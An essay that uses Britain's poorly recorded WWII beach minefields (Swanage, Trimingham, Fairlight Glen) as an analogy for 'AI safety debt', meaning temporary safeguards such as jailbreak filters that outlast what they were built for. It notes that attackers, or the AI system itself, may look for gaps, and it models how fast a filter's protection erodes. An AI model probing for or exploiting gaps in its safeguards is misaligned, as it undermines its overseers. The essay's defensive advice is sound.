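Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal's *United Kingdom Beach Mine Fields* (2026) describes inexperienced, hurried troops with no settled drills for laying, marking or recording mines. The danger was obvious at once. In September 1940, according to his notes in the National Archives, a resident told an engineer officer by telephone that he had counted 13 mines lying loose on the shore opposite his house. He had warned the troops about the position while they were laying the mines. Eastern Command, the army headquarters for the region, also warned in 1940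 that recovering the mines would cause many casualties unless units kept accurate records.

In 1944 the war secretary, Sir James Grigg, told Parliament that he knew of no minefield without a record, according to Hansard, the official report of its debates. He conceded that troops had marked the general areas but not necessarily the position of every mine. Records could also be lost. At Fairlight Glen in Sussex, a mine killed the officer in charge while he was carrying the plan, according to a magazine report quoted by Historymap's *Mine Clearance*, a local history page.

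Time's *War on the Beaches* reported 96 deaths in clearing the first 205,000 mines, or one for every 2,100. The Draeger Brigade lost one man for every 6,500. Better records may explain part of this threefold difference. But the most common British beach mine also held 11.4 kilograms of explosive, and corrosion weakened its spring, so a lighter touch could set it off.

The sea and cliff falls moved many mines, which made even accurate maps of little use. At Trimingham in Norfolk, cliff falls buried mines too deep for detectors to find. Hansard records that the war secretary, John Strachey, told Parliament in January 1951 that it was "physically impossible to remove these mines". Two soldiers died trying to clear the site in May 1953. The beach reopened in 1966 according to Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal, or in 1972 according to Evans.

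Wires that tied the mines together could have kept many of them in place. The army began using such wires as early as the winter of 1940, when Sergeant Fred Hinton's section started replacing a hastily laid minefield in Kent. In about 11 months the section lifted 3,500 mines and laid 7,000 new ones, all wired together and mapped. Two men died early in the work. Laying the mines properly the first time would have avoided the dangerous lifting, but it would have left beaches unmined for longer during the summer when an invasion seemed most likely.

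Some of the people harmed by the haste had no part in the decision. At Swanage in Dorset, troops had laid 117 mines. Three clearance operations lifted only five and found signs that 54 others had exploded, which left 58 unaccounted for. The authorities still issued a clearance certificate in 1950. Five years later, five boys died after tampering with a mine that had probably washed ashore. Robert Key, a survivor who became a member of parliament, said that the officer in charge had refused to sign the certificate and that his superiors had overruled him.

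### Temporary fixes that stay in place

The threat of invasion had receded by 1943, but people at Trimingham had to live with the mines for at least another 23 years. An AI safeguard can also outlast the conditions it was made for, but in this case the threat has grown, and the developer still relies on a measure that suited an earlier model.

Software engineers call the future cost of a shortcut technical debt. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) applies the idea to AI, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The paper argues that this debt is growing quickly because developers racing to release new capabilities often choose safety measures that won't work on more advanced models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* likewise warns that some techniques may work only up to a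 certain level of capability. If several layers of defence share that limit, they may all fail together.

Safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. A programmer usually knows how to replace a clumsy piece of code, while closing a safety gap may require solving an open scientific problem. A gap can also widen while the safeguard stays the same, because the model's abilities or uses have changed. Attackers, or the AI system itself, may look for the gap. And much of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did at Swanage, which gives the developer less reason to fix gaps early.

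Suppose an expert needs 7 hours to get past a filter, and the developer needs 2 hours to respond after noticing the first attempt. If better tools double the attacker's speed every four months, the unchanged filter will stop giving the developer enough time after about seven months. After a year, it will hold for only 52 minutes.

A developer that discovers a new jailbreak today should still block it today, even if the block is crude and a better one will take months. Taking on this debt of unfinished work makes sense if the developer knows what work remains and can do it. The position paper therefore proposes a register of "debt cards", which link each claim about safety to the evidence for it and to the decisions that rest on it. The register would make it easier to notice when evidence is out of date, but someone with the authority to stop a release would still have to act on it.

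Missing documentation can make even a good repair risky. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats it as a separate type of technical debt because it hides the reasons for design choices from outsiders. If nobody wrote down why a filter blocks a certain address, a later engineer can't tell whether removing the block is safe.

### What to settle before building

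Even in an emergency, a defender can write down what the barrier is, where it is, what it should delay and for how long. For an AI safeguard, the record should include the safeguard's assumptions, such as that agents can't exchange messages. More than one person should have a copy, because a plan was lost at Fairlight Glen when an officer died. The Allied authorities in the Netherlands kept a field copy and a master copy of each minefield map and compared them when the work was finished.

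The defender should also set an end date and decide which events would bring it forward. The filter in the example needs a review well before the seventh month, and sooner if the developer releases a stronger model or testers get past the filter in less than 2 hours. For a minefield, the event might be the end of the invasion threat, after which clearing becomes more urgent each winter as the mines corrode and shift.

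An end date achieves little unless someone is already responsible for the replacement and has the money and staff to build it. For a minefield, the replacement may simply be cleared ground, but clearing it requires wires, maps and trained engineers. If replacing an AI safeguard depends on unsolved research, the developer can't promise a delivery date, so it should decide in advance what it will switch off if the old safeguard expires before the new one is ready, such as internet access, a risky training run or public access to the model.
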